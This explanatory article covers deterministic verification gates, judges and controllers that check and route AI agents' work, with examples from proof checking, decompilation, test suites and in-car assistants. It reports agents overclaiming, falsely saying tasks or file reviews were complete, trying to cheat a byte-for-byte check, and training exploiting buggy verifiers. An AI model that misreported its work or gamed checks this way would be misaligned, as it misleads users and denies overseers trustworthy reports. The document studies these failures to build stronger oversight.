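# Objective checks as gates for routing AI agents, and what to do where no such check exists

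## What a verification gate is

A verification gate is an ordinary computer program that checks a piece of work from an AI agent and decides whether the work may move on. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It acts through tools (editing a file, running a command, querying a database), sees the result and chooses its next action. Conventional software around the model runs this loop. Developers often call this software a harness, but "controller" is more descriptive because the software also decides what happens to the work. When the model submits work, the controller can accept it, ask for another attempt, send the task back to an earlier stage, escalate it to a stronger model or a person, or abstain, which means ending the run without an answer and stating why. The controller makes this routing decision many times in a long task.

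Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a small real case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. A developer's server kept failing with errors about missing database tables. The coding agent added calls to create the tables at start-up and reported that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine threw away every block of SQL because each block began with a comment.

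Suppose no developer had been watching. A controller that has only the agent's claim that it fixed the problem has little reason not to accept the work. If the controller instead starts the server and queries the database for a list of its tables, it has a fact to act on and can send the work back with the list attached.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

Reports of this kind are often wrong. Yang and colleagues took one work report from each of several hundred recorded developer sessions and compared its claims with the log of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. Such a claim does not always mean the work failed. One agent created the four files it had promised but got the new total wrong. But in a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3%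 overstated what the work had achieved.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents opened the files that a review task covered, which can be checked without judging the quality of the review. They ran twelve models on five tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The files fit into every model's context window, and a file counted as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response misled the reader, usually by explicitly claiming a full review. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

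Asking the agent to recheck its work does not establish that the work is correct. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a finished task item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and the feature worked, but the developer's next message was an error about a missing database column.

Asking for a probability doesn't help much either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real code repositories. A fresh instance of the same model then inspected each patch, without being able to run anything, and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but its actual success rate was 35%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. A controller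 could correct for consistent optimism by subtracting a constant. The harder problem is that the reviewers were barely better than chance at rating correct patches above wrong ones. The probability that a correct patch got the higher estimate was between 0.51 and 0.58 for the three models in the study, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. These models date from around the start of 2026 and newer ones may judge better, though Smyth and colleagues tested a later generation and still found its reports unreliable.

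An agent's report can still be useful, and it may be fairly reliable when the agent admits to falling short. *AgentSWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build and tune other agents. All nine unsupported final reports there claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a controller should by default accept an agent's admission that it didn't finish and check any claim that it did.

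An outside check examines the result of an agent's work instead of the agent's claim about it. In the flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. That record is ground truth, a fact independent of the model's opinion. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls it crucial for agents to get ground truth from their environment at each step, for example from tool results or from running code. Independence helps because a model that misread the bug will tend to misread the patch as well, but its beliefs don't change the rows a database query returns.

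The check still has to test the right fact. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the user's pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) tracked a branch in a different copy of the repository, so it never received the changes. A gate that relied on the tests would have accepted this work, whereas comparing the latest commit on the pull request with the agent's commit would have shown that the changes were missing.

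### Where the idea comes from

Software companies used gates long before they used agents. Microsoft's *Use release gates to protect quality* says a quality gate has one purpose, to determine whether the application can go to production. Quality assurance departments used to decide this by hand, from documents and guidelines. Teams that release continuously try to automate the checks, because any manual step can hold up the rest. InfoQ's definition stresses that software cannot proceed to the next step of the pipeline if it misses the required measure.

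The training of language models is a second origin of verification gates. Developers had commonly scored a model's answers with a reward model, a second model that learns to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards", which replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else. By April 2026, *The Past Is Not Past* described the method as the dominant paradigm, with checks such as exact matching of an answer or running a generated program in a sandbox. A gate can use the same verification function after training, when the model is in use. The result then determines what happens to one piece of work and doesn't change the model.

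### Gates, judges and guards

Writers on agents use "verification" for anything from a model rereading its own answer to a formal proof. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) use the word as software engineers do, for checking whether one product of one run meets a stated condition, and they claim no guarantee about all possible runs. They also give separate names to three components that are easy to confuse.

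A gate is a deterministic verifier made of program logic, such as a pattern match, a test of whether a value belongs to a permitted set, a compiler, or a test runner, and it needs no model call. A judge is a call to a language model with one question that no gate can answer. Its verdict is binding because the controller enforces it, not because the model is assumed to be reliable. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, a program could establish which files the agent had opened, but a model was needed to decide whether the wording of the final response amounted to a claim of full coverage.

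A guard controls the agent's loop without checking whether anything is correct. It may refuse to repeat an identical action, end a run after too much unreadable output, or truncate a long tool result. Some writers use the term differently; Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, calls the check itself a "guard function". The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. Afoud and Wu's own small pilot gave the same agents both gates and guards, so it is not yet known how much of the improvement came from the gates.

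Afoud and Wu set four conditions for an act of verification. The first, externality, requires the verdict to come from a component other than the one that produced the work. Program logic meets this condition easily. A second call to the same model meets it only nominally, and they concede that this was true of their own judges, which shared the blind spots of the model they were checking.

The controller must also enforce the verdict, so that the model cannot treat it as advice. A test suite is not a gate if a coding agent can see a failure, decide that it is unrelated, and continue.

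Pairing ties each verifier to one level of the specification, so that a rejection also shows where the fault arose. Afoud and Wu borrow this from the V-model, a scheme in software engineering that matches each stage of design with a stage of testing of the same scope. Their levels are the original request, its division into subtasks, and the single step. Take a repository in which timestamps lose their time zone:

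- For a single edit, gates check that the patch applies, that the file parses and that the edit's own tests pass.
- For the division into subtasks, a gate runs the rest of the test suite. If three tests that parsed the old format now fail, each edit may be right on its own while the plan that combined them was wrong, and the work goes back to planning.
- For the request, the test that originally failed must now pass. A judge gets the remaining question, whether the patch fixed the issue or only the test that came with it.

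Finally, bounded termination means that each level can reject only a fixed number of times. Once a level reaches its limit, the controller ends the run and abstains, naming the level and the cause (for example, the patch for the second edit would not apply), rather than falling back on a worse answer.

Current products meet these conditions in part. Anthropic's guide to hooks in Claude Code, its coding agent, describes shell commands that the controller runs at fixed points. A command that runs when the agent is about to finish can block it from stopping and make it keep working, so the command is a gate with authority. Other hooks ask a model to decide, so they act as judges. But if a finishing hook blocks the agent eight times in a row with no tool call in between, Claude Code by default overrides the hook and ends the turn with a warning. This bounds the loop, as Afoud and Wu require,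 but the agent returns work that failed its check, where they would want an abstention.

### How a verdict can be wrong

A deterministic gate gives the same verdict on the same work every time, which makes it easy to debug, but the verdict can still be wrong. A gate passes any work whose fault lies outside the condition it tests, so Afoud and Wu write that determinism provides "repeatability, not correctness." In their pilot, a model submitted a finish command with three dots instead of an answer, and all seven gates for final answers passed it. A judge caught the fault, and a new gate against it then took three lines of code.

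Since the work can be right or wrong and the verifier can pass or reject it, there are four outcomes.

| | Verifier passes the work | Verifier rejects the work |
|---|---|---|
| Work is correct | True accept | False reject |
| Work is wrong | False accept | True reject |

The three dots were a false accept. Yang and colleagues' collection includes another, in which a rebuilt plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds. The test used a stand-in for the real service, and the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. False accepts are dangerous because nothing flags the error, so the controller moves on and later steps build on the bad result.

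False rejects can at least be noticed, because they cause retries and escalations that achieve nothing. Anthropic's evaluation guide describes a benchmark task in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and "failed" the test as written, although its solution served the user better. The guide also mentions coding tasks that asked for a script without naming a file path, while the tests looked for it at one particular path, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail.

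Two rates describe a verifier's behaviour. The true accept rate, τ, is the share of correct work it passes, and the false accept rate, f, is the share of wrong work it passes. How far to trust a pass depends on both rates and on how often the agent's work is correct.

False accepts are also more likely to matter when a process searches for them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined realistic bugs in verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code. The bugs made the verifiers accept whole classes of wrong answers, and search and reinforcement-learning methods exploited them, producing behaviour with high reward and low correctness. An agent that keeps retrying against a single faulty gate runs a milder search of the same kind.

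Sometimes the verifier cannot reach a verdict because the test runner crashed or the database did not respond. *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026), a framework that adjusts an agent's model, tools and permissions during a task, therefore uses three verdicts: pass, fail and indeterminate. The verifier returns diagnostic evidence with the verdict. Only a pass ends the task as a success. A fail or an indeterminate verdict leads to a diagnosis, and Babu warns against reading either as proof that the model is too weak. Missing information, a missing tool, a refused permission or an exhausted budget can all stop a capable model, and switching to a stronger one would then cost more without fixing the problem.

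A controller that accepts only pass or fail has to count indeterminate cases as one or the other. In Claude Code, a hook script blocks an action if it exits with code 2 and does not block it if it exits with code 0. If the script breaks and exits with some other code, the action goes ahead in most cases and the user sees an error notice, unless the developer has set the hook to block on failure. This default is reasonable for a script that tidies up formatting, but wrong for a gate in front of a payment or a deletion, because a broken check would let everything through.

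## Sources of truth an agent can check against

A gate compares an agent's work with something the agent's opinion cannot change. How much a pass establishes depends on the check. A proof checker tests every step of an argument, whereas a text search can establish only that an answer occurs somewhere in a document. The table lists the main kinds of check roughly from strongest to weakest, by how much of the request a pass confirms. The order can change with the task, since a single database lookup may fully confirm a flight booking.

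| Check | What it compares | What a pass leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Each step of a formal proof with the rules of logic | Whether the formal statement means what people intended | Writing the statement and proof in a formal language |
| Reference program | A new program's machine code or outputs with those of an existing program | Faults in the original and, if only outputs match, inputs that nobody ran | Obtaining and running the original |
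| Test suite | Behaviour on chosen inputs with expected results | Behaviour on all other inputs | Writing tests and maintaining a place to run them |
| Compiler or type checker | Code with the rules of the programming language | Whether the program does the right thing | A little computing time |
| Schema or constraint | Data with a declared list of permitted forms and values | Whether a permitted value is the right one | Writing the rules |
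| Record or earlier tool result | A claim or identifier with stored data | Whether the record is relevant and current | One lookup |
| Retrieved document | The text of an answer with text the agent has read | Whether the document supports the answer | A text search |

### Why checking is often easier than producing

Gates are practical because checking a solution often takes far less work than finding one. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits.

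*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such a check helps when a model makes many attempts at the same problem. On a set of real software issues, a model of that period solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, because the repository's tests could identify an attempt that worked. The paper also covered mathematics problems without an automatic check. A small model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of them within 100 attempts and to 98.44% within 10,000. But when majority voting or a reward model had to choose the final answer, the biggest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because neither method could reliably pick out the correct answers the model had produced.

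People can create some of this asymmetry in advance. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that good tests spare a reviewer from reading the code line by line. *rethinking verifiability* separates tasks that come with their own tests from tasks that need privileged information, such as the correct answer. This difference matters for routing because a developer can use an answer key to train a model, but an agent at work usually faces a question nobody has answered yet, so its gate needs a check that works without the answer.

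For some tasks, checking an answer takes as much work as producing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

One of his examples of easy checking seems too optimistic. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that the pages load and the buttons respond, but will probably miss a security hole or a payment that goes to the wrong account.

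### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof against the rules of Lean's logic. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms in every case it covers, which no finite set of tests could establish.

The largest demonstration so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says where a function connected to the prime numbers can equal zero. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, too many for a person to read. A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal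 statement was correct, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that the proof was valid.

To confirm the third point, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library, to rule out the possibility that the library changes the meaning of a term and proves something easier. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked the axioms, and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, an author could prove the theorem simply by assuming it as an axiom.

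The problem had been open for more than 150 years, but checking its proof took less than half an hour. One checker, con-leche, accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80. Checking needs more substantial memory, and Sutherland advises having about 50 GB for con-leche.

Volunteers used several checkers because a kernel can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models found a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so unless asked.

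The developers responded by verifying the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a proof that one checker, con-leche, cannot accept a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The proof rules out mistakes in con-leche's own code but does not cover the compiler that turns the code into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, since the two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same bug.

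Even here, some checks returned no verdict. Older versions of con-leche and its Rust counterpart declined the Riemann proof because they did not support one of its data types. Another checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. A controller that counted these results as failures would have rejected a correct proof.

### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

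A proof checker cannot verify that the theorem it has accepted is the one people wanted. Mathlib formulates the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, with one clause to exclude the negative even numbers and another to exclude 1. A person has to read this and check that it matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* works through the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis by removing one clause at a time. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because the zeta function is zero at −2. Removing the clause about 1 makes no difference, because the value Mathlib assigns to the function there isn't zero. Mathematically, the function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one, about −0.977. Loeffler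 and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the work behind this construction. Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis omitted the clause about 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been zero, that statement would have been trivially false.

A small error in a formal statement can be hard to see. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would eventually notice this error, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous for a gate, since an agent can prove it and pass.

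In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, the Xena Project counted around 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary. A controller that checked only whether the code compiled would have passed the paper's main claim without verifying it.

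The amount people must read also varies widely. The Riemann statement is short because experts had already vetted the definitions in Mathlib. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Even short results can be described loosely. When Artificial Wasteland audited 26 Lean files behind its own web pages, six kernels accepted every file, but *The Footprint Moved* reports that thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

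### Comparison with a reference program

Proving properties of a whole production system takes a lot of work, so engineers may prove them for a simpler model and compare the two. The Lean project's website describes how Amazon Web Services does this for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers write a runnable model in Lean and prove security properties of it. They then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results, a method called differential testing. The proof covers the whole model, but the production code could still behave differently on inputs the engineers didn't run.

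A reference can give a much stronger guarantee when the new program has to match it exactly. Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games often work this way. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that in "matching" decompilation, they try to write code that reproduces the original program byte for byte when built with the original compiler and settings. Identical machine code behaves identically on every input, so this check avoids the main weakness of tests, which is that they usually cover only some inputs. An agent can also keep checking its attempts for hours without a person grading each one.

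The comparison can also help when an attempt fails. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* presents a controller that records how much of the beginning matches and where the first difference occurs. The controller lets an agent commit a change only if the match has improved. People still make the decisions about style and legality.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) shows what can happen before such a check exists. Maurice Heumann and several collaborators had three agents rebuild a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their work. After a month, the agents had covered about 80% of the game. It launched, showed its main menu and loaded maps, so the team believed the work was good. But the code, though readable, was wrong. Agents had invented some logic, removed other logic that they considered unnecessary, and replaced simple reads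 of configuration variables with lookups that were orders of magnitude slower.

The reviewing agent had the original game, but nobody had defined what counted as correct. The team also wanted to modernize the game, so the reviewer did not treat every difference as a bug. It often accepted one because the coding agent had justified it in a comment. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic pass or fail on whether each function matched the original, and the team put off modernization. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, the agents at first tried to cheat the new byte-for-byte check. But by October 2026, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched.

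The remaining functions may still be correct, because different machine code can do the same thing. Exact matching rejects such code, and it would also reject a deliberate security fix. A match also doesn't make the source code good. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* calls for code that a developer of that era could plausibly have written, without oddities included only to trigger a compiler quirk.

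Outside games, TechSpot suggests the same approach for replacing old bank software, where the old and new systems can process the same jobs. Comparing outputs allows the code to differ, but it no longer guarantees the same behavior on inputs nobody tried.

### Test suites

Most new software has no original to match, so developers test it on chosen inputs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how this works in SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues from real code repositories. Each task has two sets of tests:

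- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once a human developer's fix is in place. They check that the agent has resolved the issue.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check that the agent has not broken anything else.

A gate needs both the tests that the fix should make pass and the tests that passed before it. An agent could make the failing tests pass by breaking another feature, or keep the others passing by changing nothing. The controller should also check that the first set fails on the unmodified code, because a test that already passes there is no evidence that the agent fixed anything.

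OpenAI writes that an edit solves the issue if the first set of tests passes, but this depends on how much the tests cover. In one task, a function crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), and the test checks that the function now handles that expression. OpenAI presents this as a good test, and it probably is for an honest attempt, but an edit that handled only this expression would also pass.

Tests can also require something the task description leaves out. In another task, the issue reports that a library ignores one of its options, but the test passes only if the library displays the exact wording of a warning that developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI discarded many tasks for faults like this.

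Most of the work in a test suite comes before the agent starts, when someone has to decide what the software should do and write it down as tests. An agent can write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood the request, the tests may be wrong in the same way. OpenAI also found that a faulty test environment can make tests fail regardless of what code the agent wrote.

### Compilers, type checkers and schemas

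A compiler or type checker compares a program with the rules of its language. A pass establishes that the program is well formed and, in a language with strict types, that functions receive the kinds of data they accept. These guarantees hold however the program runs, but they do not cover whether it does what was intended. For example, a false version of Fermat's theorem compiled without error. A compiler is still a good first gate because it takes little compute and its error message usually gives the agent a line to fix.

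An agent's plan can be checked in the same way. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan as a graph of steps, each with the data it reads and writes. Before the agent runs, a program can find a step that reads a value no earlier step produces. A second layer checks whether earlier steps establish the conditions that each later step needs. On samples of software tasks and questions about AI papers, plans that passed these checks performed 11.94% better on average than plans that failed. An agent may fill the gap in a failed plan by itself, so a failed check is better used to send the plan back for revision than to abandon the task.

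A schema defines the form and values that a piece of data may have. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) uses schemas to check an in-car assistant before it acts. If the assistant tries to open the window "FRONT", the gate rejects the call because the tool accepts only listed names such as "DRIVER" and "PASSENGER". The gate cannot check whether the user wanted the driver's window or the passenger's.

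A constraint can be more than a list of permitted values. One rule in the car's policy requires the assistant to close every window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The assistant proposes to turn on the air conditioning. The program works out the resulting state of the car, finds that two windows would break the rule, and returns the two calls that would close them. The assistant only has to copy these calls into its next draft.

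A language model translates the written policy into these rules. If it gets a threshold wrong, the gate will enforce the wrong policy every time. Formal statements have the same problem, but fewer people are likely to read the translation here.

### Records and earlier tool results

Many of an agent's mistakes concern facts that the controller has already stored. In the in-car system, one gate checks that every identifier in a proposed action appears in earlier tool results, so the assistant cannot set a navigation destination using an identifier it made up. Another gate compares the reply with the log of actions. If the assistant says that it has closed all the windows but has not called the tool for closing them, the gate sends the draft back for revision. A similar gate catches the assistant calling something impossible without trying the tool that would show whether it is.

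These lookups need few resources, but an identifier can be genuine and still belong to the wrong place. Stored results also go out of date. Bouchekir and colleagues therefore update the last observation with the predicted effect of each later action, and mark a value as unknown if they cannot predict the effect. For an important outcome, a fresh query is safer than the log, which may record only that the agent requested an action.

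The results of the in-car system suggest where such checks help. In a test with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each, the system succeeded in 90% of attempts on tasks that tempt the assistant to make something up, and in 50% on tasks with ambiguous requests. A plausible explanation is that code can check whether the assistant asked a question and the user said yes, but not whether the assistant should have asked. However, the paper gives no baseline for each type of task, so the ambiguous requests may have been harder.

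Overall, a single attempt succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the organizers' baseline. An attempt used 362,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with the baseline's 82,000. Besides its gates, the system uses a model to review uncertain findings and revise rejected drafts.

### Occurrence in a retrieved document

When an agent answers a question from documents, the simplest gate searches everything it has retrieved for the text of the answer. Afoud and Wu call this a grounding check. A pass shows that the answer appears in the retrieved material, so the check catches a name or number that the model made up.

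A text search can establish that an agent's answer appears in a retrieved document, but little else. For example, one question asks for the son of an Italian navigator who explored the eastern coast of a continent for England. The correct answer is Sebastian Cabot. If the agent had retrieved a page about the family and answered "John Cabot", the answer would have passed because the father's name would have been on the page. The gate can also reject correct work, such as when the agent adds up figures from two documents and neither contains the total. A text search cannot determine whether a passage supports an answer, because that depends on what the passage means.

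## How a verdict decides the agent's next step

After a check returns a verdict, the controller still has to choose what happens to the work. A patch that failed its tests may need another attempt, a better plan, a tool the agent lacks, or a decision from a person. A short routine in ordinary code can make most of these choices.

### The control loop

A minimal routine can combine two designs. Afoud and Wu supply the levels (the request, the plan and the single step) and the order of the checks. Babu supplies the indeterminate verdict and the diagnosis of a failure. The controller runs the routine each time the agent submits work:

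```
decide(work, level):
    result = run_gates(work, level)              # no model call
    if result is PASS and this level has a judge:
        result = run_judge(work, level)          # one model call

    if result is PASS:
        return ACCEPT

    if result is INDETERMINATE:
        route, stage = RUN_CHECK_AGAIN, level
    else:
        cause = diagnose(result.evidence)
        if cause lies in this piece of work:  route, stage = RETRY, level
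        if cause lies in an earlier stage:    route, stage = GO_BACK, that stage
        if the model is too weak:             route, stage = ESCALATE, level
        if cause is unknown or unfixable:     return ABSTAIN(level, result.evidence)

    spent[stage] = spent[stage] + 1
    if spent[stage] > limit[stage]:
        return ABSTAIN(stage, result.evidence)
    return route, with result.evidence
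```

The gates run first because they take almost no compute. The judge receives only work that has passed every gate, so the controller never calls a model to find out that a file doesn't parse. Afoud and Wu suggest using a judge more freely during development and turning each fault it keeps finding into a gate. Once the system is in use, the judge is then left with questions about meaning that no program can settle.

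The routine counts each failure against the stage that has to redo the work. If it counted failures only against the failing step and reset the count for every new plan, a poor planner could keep the loop running forever. Even so, the limits multiply, so allowing two repeats of the plan and two of each step permits nine attempts at the same piece of work.

When the budget runs out, the controller abstains and passes on the information it has. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which inspect an agent's tool calls before they run, permanently block a call once the agent has used up its retries. They then alert a person and forward the full history with all the feedback the agent received.

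### Why the controller should enforce the verdict

A simpler design would show the verdict to the agent and let it decide what to do next. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested this in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, using a fault in which a web service ignores part of a request, such as a misnamed filter, and returns a believable number without an error. Of the 15 public research services they probed, 11 had at least one silent fault of this general kind.

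Their controller tests each count with two more queries. Suppose a catalogue lists 120 liver samples, of which 45 are frozen. The counts of frozen (45) and non-frozen (75) liver samples must add up to 120. If the service ignores the freezing condition, both queries return 120, and their sum of 240 proves that the service did not answer the request.

Seven open models then answered counting questions through services with faults like this one. The table gives the average share of wrong answers, the lowest and highest share for any model, and the share of correct answers when the service worked properly.

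| What the controller does when the check fails | Wrong answers | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warns, and permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the number | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 84.9% |

The agents noticed the warnings, since their stated confidence dropped and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but most agents reported the number anyway. Permission to abstain helped a lot on average but hardly at all for some models. Newer models were no safer without a guard. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulty runs. A warning cut this to 11.3%, but two related models still gave wrong answers more than half the time when warned. When the number was withheld, none of the three had a wrong-answer rate above 1.4%.

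A judge needs evidence for its verdict to be worth enforcing. Blocking on a judge's verdict still left 70.8% of answers wrong when the judge could not see the results of the extra queries, compared with 6.1% when the same judge could see them.

The controller mostly prevented wrong answers by abstaining, so correct answers in faulty runs also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. The 1.7% figure covers faults that the check can detect. On six new types of fault, the controller on its own reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

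Dip and colleagues do not enforce every check, because some are rules learned from past responses, such as that a certain field is always positive, and these rules can be wrong. If a rule has held on *n* clean examples, they estimate its false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2) and let it withhold a result only if this is at most 1%, which takes 98 examples. No learned rule reached that number in their runs, so only the exact checks were binding and the learned ones remained advisory.

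### What a rejection should tell the agent

An agent that receives only the verdict "invalid" has to guess what to change. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared different error messages in 50 small text adventures. A model submitted a plan of up to four commands and had up to four attempts. In one game it planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the second command failed. The plainest message contained only the verdict that the command was not admissible. Fuller messages added the failed command's position and text, and the fullest also listed commands that would work at that point, such as taking the spork from the chest.

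With the plainest message, a 14-billion-parameter model won 14 games and an 8-billion-parameter model won 8. Adding the position and the rejected command raised their wins to only 18 and 9. Adding the valid alternatives raised them to 36 and 29, and presenting the message as structured data or ordinary prose made almost no difference. More attempts did not make up for missing information in a subset of 15 games, where doubling the limit from four attempts to eight won no more games with the plainest message.

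Both models are small and old by current standards, and few real tasks come with a complete list of valid moves. The in-car assistant described earlier is an exception, since its gates can calculate the exact calls that would satisfy the policy. A test suite usually can't list the correct patches, but it can report what happened when it ran. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a failed program check returns the full error trace and the specific condition that failed.

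Feedback also seems to help on harder work. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove claims about whether programs are equivalent. Across 1,000 evaluations, 56.4% of first proofs were correct. After the models revised their proofs using the verifier's error messages, 79.7% of final proofs were correct. Some of this improvement may come from the extra attempts, because the first figure allows only one.

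### Returning work to the stage that caused the fault

Even good feedback helps little if it goes to a step that didn't cause the error. An agent can carry out every step of a wrong plan perfectly and still fail. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced errors through pipelines in which one model plans and others work from its plan. The vast majority of failures that the pipeline could not recover from began with a flawed plan in the first step. Planners' error rates depended heavily on the task, from under 1% for the best planner on code generation to about 40% for GPT-4o on a set of exam questions.

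It is difficult to work out which agent was responsible for a failed run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tests this on multi-agent systems. When the orchestrator (the agent that directs the others) was at fault in a system called Magentic-One, the attribution was correct only 38% of the time, and accuracy was lower for a second system.

Afoud and Wu avoid much of this diagnosis by pairing each check with one level, so the level of the failed check determines where the work goes. When the plan is at fault, the controller discards only the work that depended on the faulty part.

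Babu's system instead diagnoses whether a failure came from the model, the context, the tools, the permissions or one of four other settings, and then expands only that setting. It succeeded on 91.4% of 58 simulated tasks, compared with 15.5% when diagnosis was switched off. This gap exaggerates the benefit of diagnosis, because the system stops when it has no diagnosis. A cruder controller that expanded every setting after a failure succeeded 93.1% of the time. The advantage of diagnosis was that it used fewer resources and gave the agent less access. The median task used 8,000 characters of context and no tools, while the cruder controller provided 64,000 characters and five tools.

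### A four-hop question and the fault its checks missed

Afoud and Wu's question about the navigator's son shows how a fault can slip between levels. It is a "four-hop" question, meaning that the agent must link four facts. The continent that the navigator explored is the one on which a man named Ignacio Esparza was born, so the agent has to start from his birthplace. The agent made a plan of four steps, and the controller accepted it:

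1. Find the region where Esparza was born. The agent found Guadalajara in Jalisco, Mexico, which is correct.
2. Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region. The agent answered Giovanni Battista Caviglia, which is wrong.
3. Find who explored the east coast of "the region" in the second result. The agent answered James Cook.
4. Find the navigator whose name is the third result. The agent searched until its budget ran out.

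The first three results each passed every check that applies to a single step. Each was present, had the right type, came without a tool error and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. The checks on the final answer never ran because there was no final answer.

The plan was at fault because step three needs a region, but step two returns a person. A gate that compared the two types would have caught the mismatch without calling a model and sent the work back to planning. Afoud and Wu had designed a check at this level but had not built it for the pilot, and no version of their agent solved the question. If step two had returned the wrong region instead, the types would have matched, and only a judge could have caught the error.

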